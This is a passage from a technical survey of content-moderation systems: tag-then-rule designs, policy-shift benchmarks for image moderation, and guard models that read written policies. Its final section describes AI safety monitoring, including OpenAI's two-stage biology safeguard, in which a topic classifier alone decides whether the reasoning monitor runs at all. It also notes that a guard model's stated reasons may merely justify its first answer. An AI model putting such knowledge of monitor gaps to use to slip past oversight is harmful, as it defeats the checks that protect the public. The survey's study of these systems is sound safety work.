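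Whether an error matters also depends on who uses the tags. The slot model's F1 score was 57% when it had to name the right intent, compared with 75% when it only had to decide whether a post was hateful. Mistaking dehumanisation for derogation doesn't change the verdict under a policy that bans both, though the user gets the wrong reason. Under a policy that bans only dehumanisation, the same mistake would leave the post up.

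### Hate speech on a continuous scale

The Measuring Hate Speech project combines its smaller questions into a scale instead of a yes-or-no rule. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) had 11,143 people answer ten survey items about comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. Together, they rated 50,070 comments. The planned scale runs from supportive speech at −2, through neutral speech at 0, to calls for genocide at 5.

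The researchers combined the answers with a Rasch model, a method from educational testing that estimates a pupil's ability and the difficulty of each question together. Here the comment takes the pupil's place:

$$\log \frac{p_k}{p_{k-1}} = \theta - \delta - \alpha - \tau_k$$

The left side compares the chance that a person picks answer $k$ with the chance of the next milder answer. It rises with the comment's hatefulness $\theta$ and falls with the item's difficulty $\delta$, the person's reluctance to choose harsher answers $\alpha$, and the difficulty of that particular step $\tau_k$. If $\theta - \delta - \tau_k = 1$, a person choosing between the two answers picks the harsher one 73% of the time when $\alpha = 0$ and 27% of the time when $\alpha = 2$. The model can therefore adjust for strict and lenient labellers instead of treating their disagreement as error.

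Predicting the ten answers and calculating the score from them worked slightly better than predicting the score directly, with a correlation of 0.843 against 0.839. This is an unusually easy test for the separated approach because the correct score is calculated from the ten answers, so they contain everything it depends on. A moderator's verdict, however, may depend on something that no tag covers.

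Platforms could set different cut-offs on such a scale, one removing everything above 1 and another only what is above 3. But the scale fixes which speech counts as worse, much as RSACi's levels did. If the same people answer the same items about two comments and the answers add up to the same total, a Rasch model gives both comments the same score, regardless of which items contributed to the total. A platform that cares more about threats than insults would need the ten individual answers.

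### Accuracy since 2025

Recent systems have narrowed the performance gap with direct classifiers, but the concepts they use are often not neutral descriptions. In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) asked a language model whether each adjective in a list described a post. A small network then combined the probabilities of "yes" into a verdict. Across five datasets of hate speech and counter-speech, the system's macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the classes) averaged 0.685, against 0.713 for the best direct model.

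The adjective system scored higher on two datasets, but only by about 0.01 on each, which is within the variation between runs. It did much worse at sorting counter-speech into types such as humour and denunciation, scoring 0.630 against 0.746. Its highest-scoring adjectives for offensive posts included "derogatory", "degrading" and "prejudiced". These words already contain much of the judgement, so the result shows that a verdict can be built from smaller verdicts but provides less evidence about neutral tags.

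Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, came even closer to a direct model on toxic comments, with an F1 score of 0.708 against 0.716. Their system learns its own concepts during training, and a language model helps to name them afterwards from typical phrases. The concepts do affect the verdict, since removing the most influential ones lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 when the same number were removed at random. But each name summarizes what the model happened to learn, so another platform couldn't safely write a rule around it.

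The researchers reduced bias without retraining the whole model by adjusting how much each concept counted. Replacing one group's name with another in a comment then had about half as much effect on the comment's score. F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

Even with better tags, a system still has to combine them. *RuleSafe-VL* splits platform policies into 93 small rules with 92 relations between them, such as an exception that overrides a ban. When ten current models had to infer these relations from the policy text, the best reached a macro-F1 of only 64.8%. If a person writes the decision logic, as at LinkedIn, the system doesn't have to infer the relations for every post. The models also had trouble recognising when a case lacked the context needed for a decision, and the best score was 64.5%. A policy layer can send such a case to a reviewer if its tags distinguish "absent" from "unknown".

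## PolicyShiftBench and its executable rules for images

If models have trouble combining the parts of a policy, a developer can write the policy as code and ask models only for the facts. In July 2026, Song and colleagues used this method to build PolicyShiftBench, an image benchmark that keeps the picture the same and changes the policy. They also used it to make training data for a moderation model, PolicyShiftGuard. The finished model takes the policy as text and gives a verdict in one step, without running the coded rules.

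### From recorded facts to block or pass

The benchmark has seven risk categories: nudity, violence, regulated goods such as alcohol and drugs, brands and copyright, cultural and religious sensitivity, privacy, and text inside images. Each category has a list of yes-or-no content tags, 53 in all. Some tags are *triggers*, such as a legible number plate. Others are *exemptions*, such as a medical setting, which excuses a trigger under some policies.

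Three vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text, answer every question about every image, and the majority answer becomes the tag. A coded rule then turns the tags into a decision. For an image $x$, a category $c$ and a policy $p$,

$$z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}(A_c(x))$$

Here $A_c(x)$ is the list of tags for that category, and $z$ is 1 for block and 0 for pass. This is the separated design $f_p(g(x))$, applied to one category at a time.

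Take a street photograph that shows the faces of passers-by and the number plate of a parked car. It has these privacy tags:

| Privacy tag | Street photograph |
|---|---|
| Identity document or bank card | 0 |
| QR code or barcode | 0 |
| Clear face | 1 |
| Number plate | 1 |
| Phone number, address or email | 0 |
| Scanned document | 0 |

Policy A is for a social network, where people share pictures of each other. It blocks identity documents, bank cards and contact details. Policy B is for a street-view map, and it also blocks faces and number plates.

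$$z_{\text{privacy},A}(x) = 0 \vee 0 = 0$$

$$z_{\text{privacy},B}(x) = 1 \vee 1 \vee 0 \vee 0 = 1$$

The photograph passes under A, and B blocks it. Each test prompt contains a bundle $\mathcal{B}$ of seven policies, one per category, and the correct answer is "block" if any of the seven blocks the image:

$$y(x,\mathcal{B}) = \mathbf{1}\{\exists c : z_{c,p_c}(x) = 1\}$$

If the other six policies pass the street photograph, replacing privacy policy A with B changes the answer for the whole bundle.

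PolicyShiftBench has 2,000 test cases on 265 images. Each image appears with 7.55 bundles on average, and the correct answer varies between cases for all but three images. The cases draw on 28 policies. Half of the cases, the Adaptive Split, use 16 policies that PolicyShiftGuard was also trained on. The other half, the Shift Split, use 12 new ones. Another 14 policies appear only in training, so the same list of tags is used for 42 policies. This is good evidence that the tags can be reused, but the same researchers wrote both the tags and the policies, so policies written by someone else would be a harder test.

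### Scoring a change of policy

The Policy Shift Score measures whether a model changes its answer when it should. It groups the test cases that share an image and a target category, then finds every pair in which one correct answer is "pass" and the other is "block". A pair counts only if the model gets both cases right, so each group scores

$$s = \frac{\text{pairs with both answers right}}{\text{all pairs in the group}}$$

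The final score is the average over all groups. Suppose the street photograph appears twice under policy A and once under policy B, which makes two pairs. A model that correctly blocks it under B but wrongly blocks it one of the two times under A gets one pair right, so it scores 50% for that group.

A model can have a fair F1 score and fail this test completely. Half of the test cases should be blocked, so a program that always answered "block" would catch every violation and be right in half of its flags. Its F1 would be

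$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Its Policy Shift Score would be 0, because it would get the "pass" half of every pair wrong.

| Model | Average F1 | Average Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "block" (calculated) | 66.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
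| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a model built for moderation, behaves much like the program that always blocks. Flipping a coin for each case would get both halves of a pair right a quarter of the time, for a score of about 25. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below that even though 57% of its answers were correct, so it must often have given the same answer about an image regardless of the policy.

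*Shieldstral* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 4, Meta's moderation model, relies on a framing designed for conversations and is less effective on image-only tests. Llama Guard 4 also had an F1 of just 7.1 on UnsafeBench, an older image test with one fixed policy. Its score of 1.6 therefore probably reflects weakness with images as much as trouble with changing policies.

*RuleSafe-VL* found a similar pattern with labels that human experts had checked. On its strictest measure, a model gets credit only if it judges the same image and text correctly under every audience and purpose supplied. The best tested model did so in 35.4% of cases, compared with 84.2% for trained experts.

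### Two rounds of training

Song and colleagues started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. In the first stage, they trained the model on 3,000 examples, each with an image, a bundle of policies and the answer the coded rules gave. They shuffled the order of the policies and changed their identifying numbers so that the model couldn't learn, say, that the third policy is usually the strict one.

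The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Both prompts in a pair show the same image, but the policy in $q^+$ blocks it and the policy in $q^-$ lets it pass. One part of the training penalty compares the model's scores for answering "block" to each:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\big(0,\; m - [s(\text{block} \mid q^+) - s(\text{block} \mid q^-)]\big)$$

If the margin $m$ is 1 and the two scores are 2.0 and 1.4 (all invented), the penalty is 0.4. It falls to zero once the scores are at least 1 apart. A model that uses only the image gives both prompts the same score, so it incurs the full penalty of 1.

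To measure what each component contributed, the researchers trained versions without it. In the 7B model, shuffling the policies raised the average F1 from 65.7 to 72.9 but lowered the Policy Shift Score on new policies from 67.2 to 57.5. The second stage raised that score to 70.4, while the score on familiar policies fell from 83.1 to 73.8. The average of the two scores rose by less than two points. So the second stage mostly traded some skill with familiar policies for more skill with new ones, which makes sense for a platform that often changes its rules.

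The second stage needed the pair penalty. Training on the same extra data without it lowered the average F1 to 59.2, well below the first stage's score. Training the model to write out its reasoning before answering didn't help either. That version scored 64.6 and took longer to answer.

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, on new policies, the final model's shift score is only 3.2 points above that of the first stage without shuffling. The researchers tested each trained model several times, but repeated tests don't show how much the result would vary if they trained the model again. In the earlier hate-speech work, models that differed only in their random starting point behaved quite differently.

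### Speed, and what the one-step model gets wrong

Song and colleagues justify a short, direct verdict mainly by its speed, because a guardrail often has to decide before an upload can appear. PolicyShiftGuard-7B takes 164 milliseconds on average, while Gemini 3 Flash Preview takes about six seconds. But they didn't test the obvious alternative of tagging each image and running the coded rules on the tags, so nobody knows how much slower or more accurate that would be.

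PolicyShiftBench in its current form couldn't settle the question. The three annotating models, combined with the rules, would score 100% because they produced the benchmark's correct answers. A fair comparison would need a different tagging model and labels from people.

The speed advantage also depends on how many policies a company applies. PolicyShiftGuard runs once per bundle, which for the average test image means 7.55 runs and about 1.2 seconds. A tagging model runs once, and the rules then take almost no time. If tagging took a full second, the first verdict would arrive later than PolicyShiftGuard's, but the whole set would be finished sooner. This might help a moderation company with dozens of customers, but not a site with a single policy.

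One privacy policy suggests that the coded rules would also be more accurate in some cases. Policy C is for a service that verifies people's identities, and it accepts nothing except pictures of identity documents or bank cards:

$$z_{\text{privacy},C}(x) = \neg\,\text{identity document or bank card}$$

PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right in only 15.3% of the 150 privacy cases in the Shift Split, all of which use policy C. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was right in 92%. Every privacy policy that PolicyShiftGuard was trained on blocks identity documents, and policy C reverses that. In code, the reversal takes one word, "not", and a tagging model would only have to recognise a passport or a bank card.

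The Policy Shift Score largely doesn't capture this failure, because the Shift Split has no second privacy policy, so the same picture can't pass under one privacy rule and fail under another. This helps explain why, on new policies, PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the higher shift score (70.4 against Gemini's 55.9) but Gemini gave more correct answers overall (78.3% against 69.9%). Without the privacy cases, PolicyShiftGuard would have been ahead on correct answers too, by about 80% to 76%.

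A model that accepts written policies is more flexible than coded rules. A customer can ask it to block umbrellas, for example, while a coded system would first need an umbrella tag. However, according to its model card, PolicyShiftGuard may fail on policies unlike those in the benchmark.

Other researchers have tried separation on images at the moment of decision. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling*, describe a system called CLUE, built at Meta and Rutgers University. A language model first rewrites vague rules until they are nearly objective, then splits each one into conditions. A ban on pictures of fatal injuries becomes

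$$(\text{person} \vee \text{animal}) \wedge \text{visible bloody injury} \wedge \text{death seems imminent}$$

A vision-language model checks the conditions one at a time, and the rule counts as broken only if all of them hold. Using a 76-billion-parameter model, CLUE sorted safe from unsafe images with 94.8% accuracy. This shows that the design can work in practice, but it is little evidence that tags can be reused, because the questions come from the rules and a new rule would require new questions about every image. *Case as Judge* comes closer to reuse, since the prompt that extracts information from a post stays the same when the policy changes.

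*RuleSafe-VL* gives another reason to use code to combine conditions. LLaVAGuard-7B, a model trained for image safety, had the highest F1 of any tested model, 83.7, for recognising which conditions about visible or written content a case met. But it scored 4.7 at working out how a policy's rules affect one another.

### Three annotators that agree

Song and colleagues collected 475,569 tags on 8,973 images, and the three models agreed unanimously on 97.5% of them. Most of the questions are easy, which raises the agreement rate. For example, a street photograph plainly contains no pork, cannabis or sex toys, so it adds three easy agreements to the total. The models disagreed on the other 2.5% of tags, an average of 1.3 per image. Disagreements may be more common among the test images, which the researchers chose because they lie close to a policy's boundary.

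Agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses. Suppose each of three models gets a certain kind of question wrong 2% of the time. If their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together about eight times in a million. If they had the same misconceptions, that rate would rise to 2%, and each error would count as unanimous.

Studies of text questions suggest that models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5% right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Better annotators would make fewer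 errors, but the remaining ones could therefore be harder to notice.

The same thing could easily happen with pictures. Wang and colleagues show a model that wrongly reported an animal's throat as slit, apparently because there was blood on the ground and on the animal's legs. They also found that a model could report a person's covered lower body as bare because the upper body was bare, which they attribute to how often bare upper and lower bodies occur together in training images. Models trained on similar pictures may well make the same mistake.

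The annotators' instructions may also influence the tags. The annotators were models that didn't see the policies, but their prompt called them content safety analysts and named the risk category. In the experiment on meals and dogs, such context sometimes changed people's descriptions, and nobody has checked whether it affected the tags here.

*RuleSafe-VL* took more precautions. It also collected provisional judgements from models, but used them only to decide which cases experts should examine. Experts settled every disagreement and audited 300 of the unanimous cases for shared mistakes.

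### Where people and the labels disagree

Song and colleagues asked people to check the finished labels, but not the individual tags. Internal reviewers who saw the image and the policies, but not the label, gave the same answer as the label in 88% of cases on the Adaptive Split and 90% on the Shift Split. When reviewers could see the label, they considered it reasonable in 95% of cases.

The 95% figure is probably too high, because it is easier to accept an answer on the screen than to reach it alone. The reviewers also worked within the project, and the researchers don't report how many cases the reviewers judged. If both results were accurate, about 5% of the labels would be faulty, and the rest of the gap would come from people misreading long bundles of rules.

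The published scores suggest that the human reviewers were stricter than the coded rules, the opposite of what Balagopalan and colleagues found with meals and dogs. On the Adaptive Split, the reviewers had an accuracy of 88% and an F1 of 89.1%. If half of their cases were labelled "block", as in the full split, they must have passed about 2% of those and blocked about 22% of the cases labelled "pass".

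There are at least two possible explanations. The reviewers may have seen violations that weren't there. Each bundle has seven policies, so a false alarm rate of only 3.5% per policy would add up to 22%. Or the reviewers may have been right and the tags wrong, because the models had overlooked something, such as a small tattoo, and the rule let the image pass.

The tags are a third possible source of error, because some combine facts that different policies need to keep apart. A single tag for "cultural taboo" covers wearing shoes on a Japanese tatami mat, standing chopsticks upright in rice and passing things with the left hand. The policies for Japanese and Indian audiences both use it, so the Indian policy blocks a picture of shoes on a tatami mat, although its written description gives other examples, such as showing the soles of one's feet. A policy for halal and kosher audiences blocks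 pork and alcohol but can't block shellfish, which kosher rules forbid, because there is no tag for it.

A rule's code can also fail to match its written description. The policy for gaming sites blocks animal slaughter "without fictional framing", but no tag records fictional framing, so the code checks for fictional gore instead. A person applying the written policy would probably allow an image from a bloodless cartoon game with a hunting trophy on the wall, but the code would block it.

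The researchers could find out which of these problems matters most by asking people to tag a sample of the test images without seeing any policy, then running the coded rules on those tags. Where the human tags led to a different verdict from the models' tags, the fault would lie in the detection layer. Where the tags matched but people still rejected the verdict, the rule, its wording or the list of tags would need checking.

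## Guard models that read a written policy

A policy-reading model can apply a new rule as soon as someone writes it, even if no tag exists for it. This makes such models the main alternative to explicit tags, provided they follow the policy they receive.

### Training on contradictory labels

*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a 9-billion-parameter language model from the company Zentropi. The model takes a policy and a post in English and returns 0 or 1.

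A model trained on one platform's decisions can learn which posts the platform removes and ignore the policy in its prompt. CoPE's developers tried to prevent this with *contradictory example training*, in which the same post appears under several policies that give it different labels. A subtle insult about someone's nationality, for example, breaks a hate-speech policy that bans microaggressions but not one that bans only violent threats. The post alone doesn't determine the label, so the model has to use the policy.

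The developers covered seven subjects, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. For each, they wrote a moderate policy and four others, from very permissive to very strict. For some subjects, they also wrote three to five small variations of each policy, such as one that only dropped a group from the list of protected groups.

Vague policies would undermine the method, because a model could fall back on a general sense of what is offensive. To find vague wording, the developers had a language model paraphrase each policy. An automated tool then labelled the same posts under both versions, and people read only the posts whose labels differed. The developers revised the policy and repeated the process until the two sets of labels matched with an F1 above 0.9. They also left out criteria that depend on outside information, such as whether a claim is true or what its author intended.

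| Test | CoPE, F1 | GPT-4o, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 91% | 87% |
| Hate speech, outside benchmark | 84% | 84% |
| Toxic speech | 90% | 75% |
| Sexual content | 89% | 82% |
| Self-harm | 88% | 88% |
| Harassment | 73% | 30% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison is out of date, but CoPE matched it and is about 1% of its size by the developers' estimate. Most of the tests used new posts and policies that were still variations on the seven training subjects. CoPE did not lead on the outside benchmark. A policy on an unrelated subject, such as cheating in video games, would be a harder test.

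### Reasoning before the verdict

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, also takes a policy and a text, but it writes out its reasoning before its conclusion. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as an open version of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding labels that matched those of human experts. OpenAI often launches a new model with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. Adjusting a policy takes less time than retraining a classifier.

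This flexibility takes a lot of computing power. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total compute, and the company uses small classifiers to decide which content the larger model should examine. OpenAI has also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can be more accurate than a model that reads the policy. A platform with a stable policy and plenty of past decisions may therefore have no reason to switch.

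### Descriptive criteria inside the prompt

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with the open-source safety group ROOST, recommends dividing a policy into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It also recommends avoiding words like "generally" and "usually", and stating which rule takes priority in a conflict. Policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) seem to work best, and each added policy lowers accuracy slightly. Real policies are much longer. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 3,014 words in Bluesky's policy and 26,298 in Meta's.

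Two of CoPE's developers, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024), had given similar advice earlier in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*. They recommend defining simple concepts first and building the harder ones from them. Their sample policy defines a protected characteristic, then a protected class, then a slur, and finally the kinds of hate speech. These definitions serve much the same purpose as the slots that Calabrese and colleagues used, but the model applies them all at once and doesn't record which ones a post met.

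A policy for teenagers' accounts comes even closer to the separated design. Vys' *Part 1* describes how the child-safety group worked with Zentropi on rules about suicide and self-harm. The policy sorts posts into categories and assigns each category one of four actions, from removal to normal display. The version for ages 13 to 15 removes posts that express active suicidal thoughts, while the version for ages 13 to 17 leaves them up behind a warning and keeps them out of recommendations. Both versions leave up responsible education about suicide.

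This is $f_p(g(x))$ written in prose, with the categories as $g$ and the table of actions as $f_p$. Vys had people label more than 1,100 items against both versions. If both versions define the categories the same way, people only needed to label each item once, by category, and a program could have looked up the action for each version.

So the advice brings descriptive criteria back, and the evidence suggests that they help. Majumdar and colleagues used Bluesky posts to test language models that read both images and text. Adding detailed rules to short label definitions roughly halved the number of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to human judgements. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' rules, so the researchers used the definitions that Hive, a tagging service, publishes for its image classes.

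Someone still has to write the policy. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) says that even experienced teams often struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and offers ready-made policies for developers to adapt. ICRA's web filters needed ready-made settings for the same reason, but hardly anyone supplied them.

### Deleting the broken rule

Suppose an airline's chatbot politely promises a customer a refund. The airline's policy $p$ forbids promising refunds, giving legal advice and being rude, so a guard model should call the conversation unsafe. If the airline deletes the rule about refunds, leaving a policy $p'$, the same conversation should be safe:

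$$h(x,p) = \text{unsafe}, \qquad h(x,p') = \text{safe}$$

A model that answers "unsafe" both times is behaving like a fixed-verdict classifier $h(x)$, even though it has a policy in its prompt.

*LPG*, a May 2026 paper from Johns Hopkins University, reports this test on three models. Two are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, one of which reasons before it answers. The third is DynaGuard-8B, which Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues built specifically to enforce rules written by users (*DynaGuard*, 2025). *LPG* also reports a separate test that changed only the order of the rules, which shouldn't affect any verdict.

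| Model | Switched to "safe" after the deletion | Accuracy, original order | Accuracy, rules reordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking version | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard-8B was the most accurate of the three on the original lists, but it followed the deletion least often and lost the most accuracy when the order changed. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown either problem.

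The 64% for plain Qwen3-4B may make the model look better than it is. A model that misses a violation answers "safe" with or without the rule, and the published scores imply that plain Qwen3-4B caught only about a third as many violations as its thinking version. But the thinking version caught slightly more violations than DynaGuard-8B, so missed violations can't explain why it switched its answer more than twice as often as DynaGuard-8B.

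The paper concludes that training on policies had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about them. That is plausible, though the researchers didn't test the model DynaGuard-8B was made from. The training data could explain it. Hoover and colleagues generated a dialogue for each of 40,000 policies, then added 40,000 examples from existing safety datasets, with the old harm labels turned into simple rules. If a dialogue nearly always comes with the same verdict, a model can do well by learning what misbehaving chatbots sound like. CoPE's contradictory examples remove that shortcut, but the test didn't include CoPE.

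Majumdar and colleagues compared guard models with the general models they came from. On ordinary Bluesky posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its built-in categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in its prompt. Llama 4, its general model, reached 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a guard model trained to accept different policies, also did worse than its general model, with an F1 of 0.13 against 0.35. Both results suggest that safety training can leave a model with verdicts that a new prompt doesn't fully replace. Song and colleagues found a similar weakness with images. Models often recognised risky content but didn't follow a changed policy.

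In a separated system, deleting a rule always stops the system from enforcing it. The tag "promises a refund" may still be present, but no rule uses it. The tag can still be wrong, and a tagging model may have a built-in standard for what counts as a problem.

### Editing rules during training

If models learn fixed verdicts because the training policies rarely change the answer, developers can deliberately change the policies. *SingGuard* (2026), from Ant Group, describes a guard model for text and images. Its developers took an item with a known label and edited the rule that applied to it. They widened or narrowed the rule, added an exemption, or changed the evidence it required, then relabeled the item. For example, if the airline's rule were narrowed to cover only refunds above $100, a promise of $50 would change from unsafe to safe. Some edits left the label unchanged, so the model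 couldn't learn that every edit reverses the answer. The developers also reworded rules, renamed them, and showed only some of them at a time.

In its slow mode, SingGuard first summarises the content, then marks each rule as hit, not hit or not applicable, and finally gives a verdict. The summary resembles a description layer, but the model writes it with the policy in view, so it may leave out details that matter only under a different policy. On tests with changing rules, this mode was right 74.2% of the time, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model.

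As a remedy, *LPG* presents a model trained on constantly varied lists of rules. On a benchmark with reordered and deleted rules, the model's accuracy was 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

### Instructions or past decisions

An operator can also show a model past decisions instead of rules. Majumdar and colleagues compared the two methods on 4,000 Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves. To test the use of past decisions, they gave each model about 100 posts, with ten typical examples for each of nine labels and ten safe posts.

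On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, had an F1 of 0.60 with instructions and 0.59 with examples. Only about 27 of those posts were harmful, too few for the difference to be meaningful. But the examples made Gemma 4, an open model, about 6.5 times slower, and multiplied the cost of running Gemini 3.5 by 2.7 and GPT-5.6 by 32.

Choosing the past decisions most similar to the new post made results worse, because the models then flagged too much. Some of the past decisions were also wrong. The researchers judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had labelled were safe. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, found that the effect of past decisions depends on the model. They helped one model, Jev, pick the right rule, but often changed only how much another, Laya, flagged.

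Instructions are also easier to edit than a library of examples. An operator can reverse a rule by changing a sentence, whereas the library may contain dozens of decisions made under the old rule.

### Accuracy and cost per item

None of these studies includes a system that tags content first and then applies coded rules, so they can't show which design is more accurate. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, because it tested models on whole policies and on one rule at a time. Each model had to list every rule a conversation broke. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level had about 29, including exceptions and conditions, and the hardest had 33 written in terms of invented concepts.

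GPT-5.5 found exactly the right set in 54.0%, 35.3% and 12.9% of cases. This measure is strict because one mistake among 29 rules counts as failure. If errors were independent, the first two results would both correspond to about 96% accuracy on each rule, and the third to about 94%. The longer list could therefore account for most of the drop from the first result to the second. Many platforms need to know only whether a post breaks any rule, which is easier.

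Splitting the policy helped weaker models most. On a metric that gives credit for nearly correct lists, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score rose from 23.6% to 52.4% when the model judged one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions already gathered for it. GPT-5.5's score rose only from 54.2% to 55.5%. Hoover and colleagues had relied on the same effect to make DynaGuard's training data. They had GPT-4o label each rule separately, then trained their own model to judge the whole policy in one step.

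*AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) measured speed and accuracy together. Its model can reason about every policy, none, or only those it predicts will be difficult.

| Model | Seconds per item | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, fixed categories | 0.8 | 74.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 8.1 | 90.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 63.0 | 82.0% |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 2.6 | 89.3% |
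| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 7.5 | 90.3% |
| AdaGuard, always reasoning | 11.6 | 89.7% |

Long reasoning mostly didn't help here, and it hurt gpt-oss-safeguard's performance. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, by contrast, more reasoning raised GPT-5.5's score by 14.5 points on the hardest policies but made little difference on the easiest. Reasoning seems to help when rules interact, which is also when a person would otherwise have to write complicated code.

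### Re-use, explanation and appeal

Suppose a platform changes a rule and wants to apply it to a million old posts. At eight seconds each, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b would take about 94 days on the four-processor machine used in the speed tests. CoPE takes under 0.2 seconds per post and would finish in less than 56 hours on one processor. Processing posts in batches would shorten both times. With stored tags, a program could apply the new rule almost immediately, unless the rule needed a new tag. Because of small policy-reading models, re-use is a weaker argument for tagging text than it was when every policy change meant retraining a classifier.

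However, the model needs the original post to judge it under a different policy, and the platform may no longer have the post or may not want anyone to open it. By contrast, the Internet Watch Foundation can check its records of abuse images against another country's law using the labels, without the images.

The models differ in how much explanation they provide for a user who appeals. CoPE gives no reason. *LPG*'s model names the broken rule, but its developers made it fast by compressing the reasoning before that answer into internal numbers nobody can read. OpenAI's guide shows gpt-oss-safeguard returning rule numbers with a short rationale, for example that a post compares a protected class to animals. The rationale gives the user a specific claim to dispute, which may be enough for many appeals.

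A model's written reason may still not be what produced its verdict. SingGuard's developers noticed that once their model had given a quick first answer, its later reasoning could simply justify that answer, so they changed the training to weaken this effect. If a user disputes a fact, staff can give a policy-reading model the correction and run it again, but they can't be sure that the correction caused any change in the verdict, as they could with a coded rule.

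### Whether better models make tags unnecessary

The argument against tags is that they compensate for weak models. People write taxonomies and coded rules because a model can't apply a long policy reliably, but GPT-5.5 already gains almost nothing from having the policy split. Reasoning made Qwen3-4B more likely to follow a deletion from the policy, and stronger models may follow edits even better. A model that reads the whole post can also use details that no tag covers. If these trends continue, a platform with one policy would be paying for a tagging system that doesn't improve its accuracy.

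I find this persuasive for a single policy applied to text, but less so elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues' test splits a policy into rules but still has the model judge whether each rule is broken, so the test doesn't compare verdicts with neutral tags. Better models should also assign tags more accurately, which would remove some of the errors that now count against separation.

A better model also can't settle what an unclear policy means. Majumdar and colleagues found that Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 usually agreed, but when they disagreed, they tended to cite different parts of Bluesky's policy. One might label a post rude while the other applied an exception and labeled it safe. Two of the researchers judged which decision was better in each disagreement, and their agreement with each other was only fair (kappa = 0.27). Tags wouldn't resolve these disagreements either, but they could show whether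 the models identified different content in the post or interpreted the rule differently.

The two designs can also be combined, because a tag's definition can serve as a short policy. A developer could ask CoPE to return 1 whenever a text mentions a weapon, whether or not the text is harmful, and pass the answer to coded rules. CoPE would suit this job well because it is restricted to what is explicit in the text. The developer would first need to test it on harmless mentions, such as a museum's description of a sword, because a model trained mainly to find violations might not tag them.

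## Biology safeguards that check topic first and danger second

OpenAI's biology safeguards also put a small classifier in front of a reasoning model. The classifier decides only whether a message concerns biology. OpenAI described this setup in the July 2025 system card (a public document on a model's tests and safeguards) for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and use software. The company had no definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards as a precaution.

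### How the two stages work

If the topic classifier flags a message, a second model reasons about which part, if any, of a taxonomy of biological threats the content falls into. That classification determines whether the user may see the content. The system scans users' messages, calls to outside tools and final answers. OpenAI also trains the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, so the system is an additional safeguard.

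The taxonomy has three main categories. *Biological weaponization* covers help that is unlikely to have any legitimate use. *High-risk dual use* covers practical help that could advance either a vaccine or a weapon. *Low-risk dual use* covers general explanation that wouldn't directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

If $t(x)$ is 1 when the topic classifier flags item $x$, and $c(x)$ is the threat category, the monitor computes

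$$y = \begin{cases} \text{allow} & \text{if } t(x) = 0 \\ f(c(x)) & \text{if } t(x) = 1 \end{cases}$$

LinkedIn's spam system worked similarly, using the answer to one question to determine whether to ask the other 17. The second stage of the biology safeguard reads the content itself, so it doesn't lose information when the first stage produces only a one-word tag. But if the topic classifier wrongly returns 0, the second stage never runs.

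OpenAI reused the same monitors for GPT-5 in August 2025 without testing them again. The 2026 system cards describe the same two stages with different components. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the first stage now covers cybersecurity as well as biology and chemistry. It has several classifiers, and a flag from any of them is enough. Some read the chatbot's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally while writing) instead of the text. The second stage is a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, so it is also a policy-reading model.

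### A topic tag and a danger taxonomy

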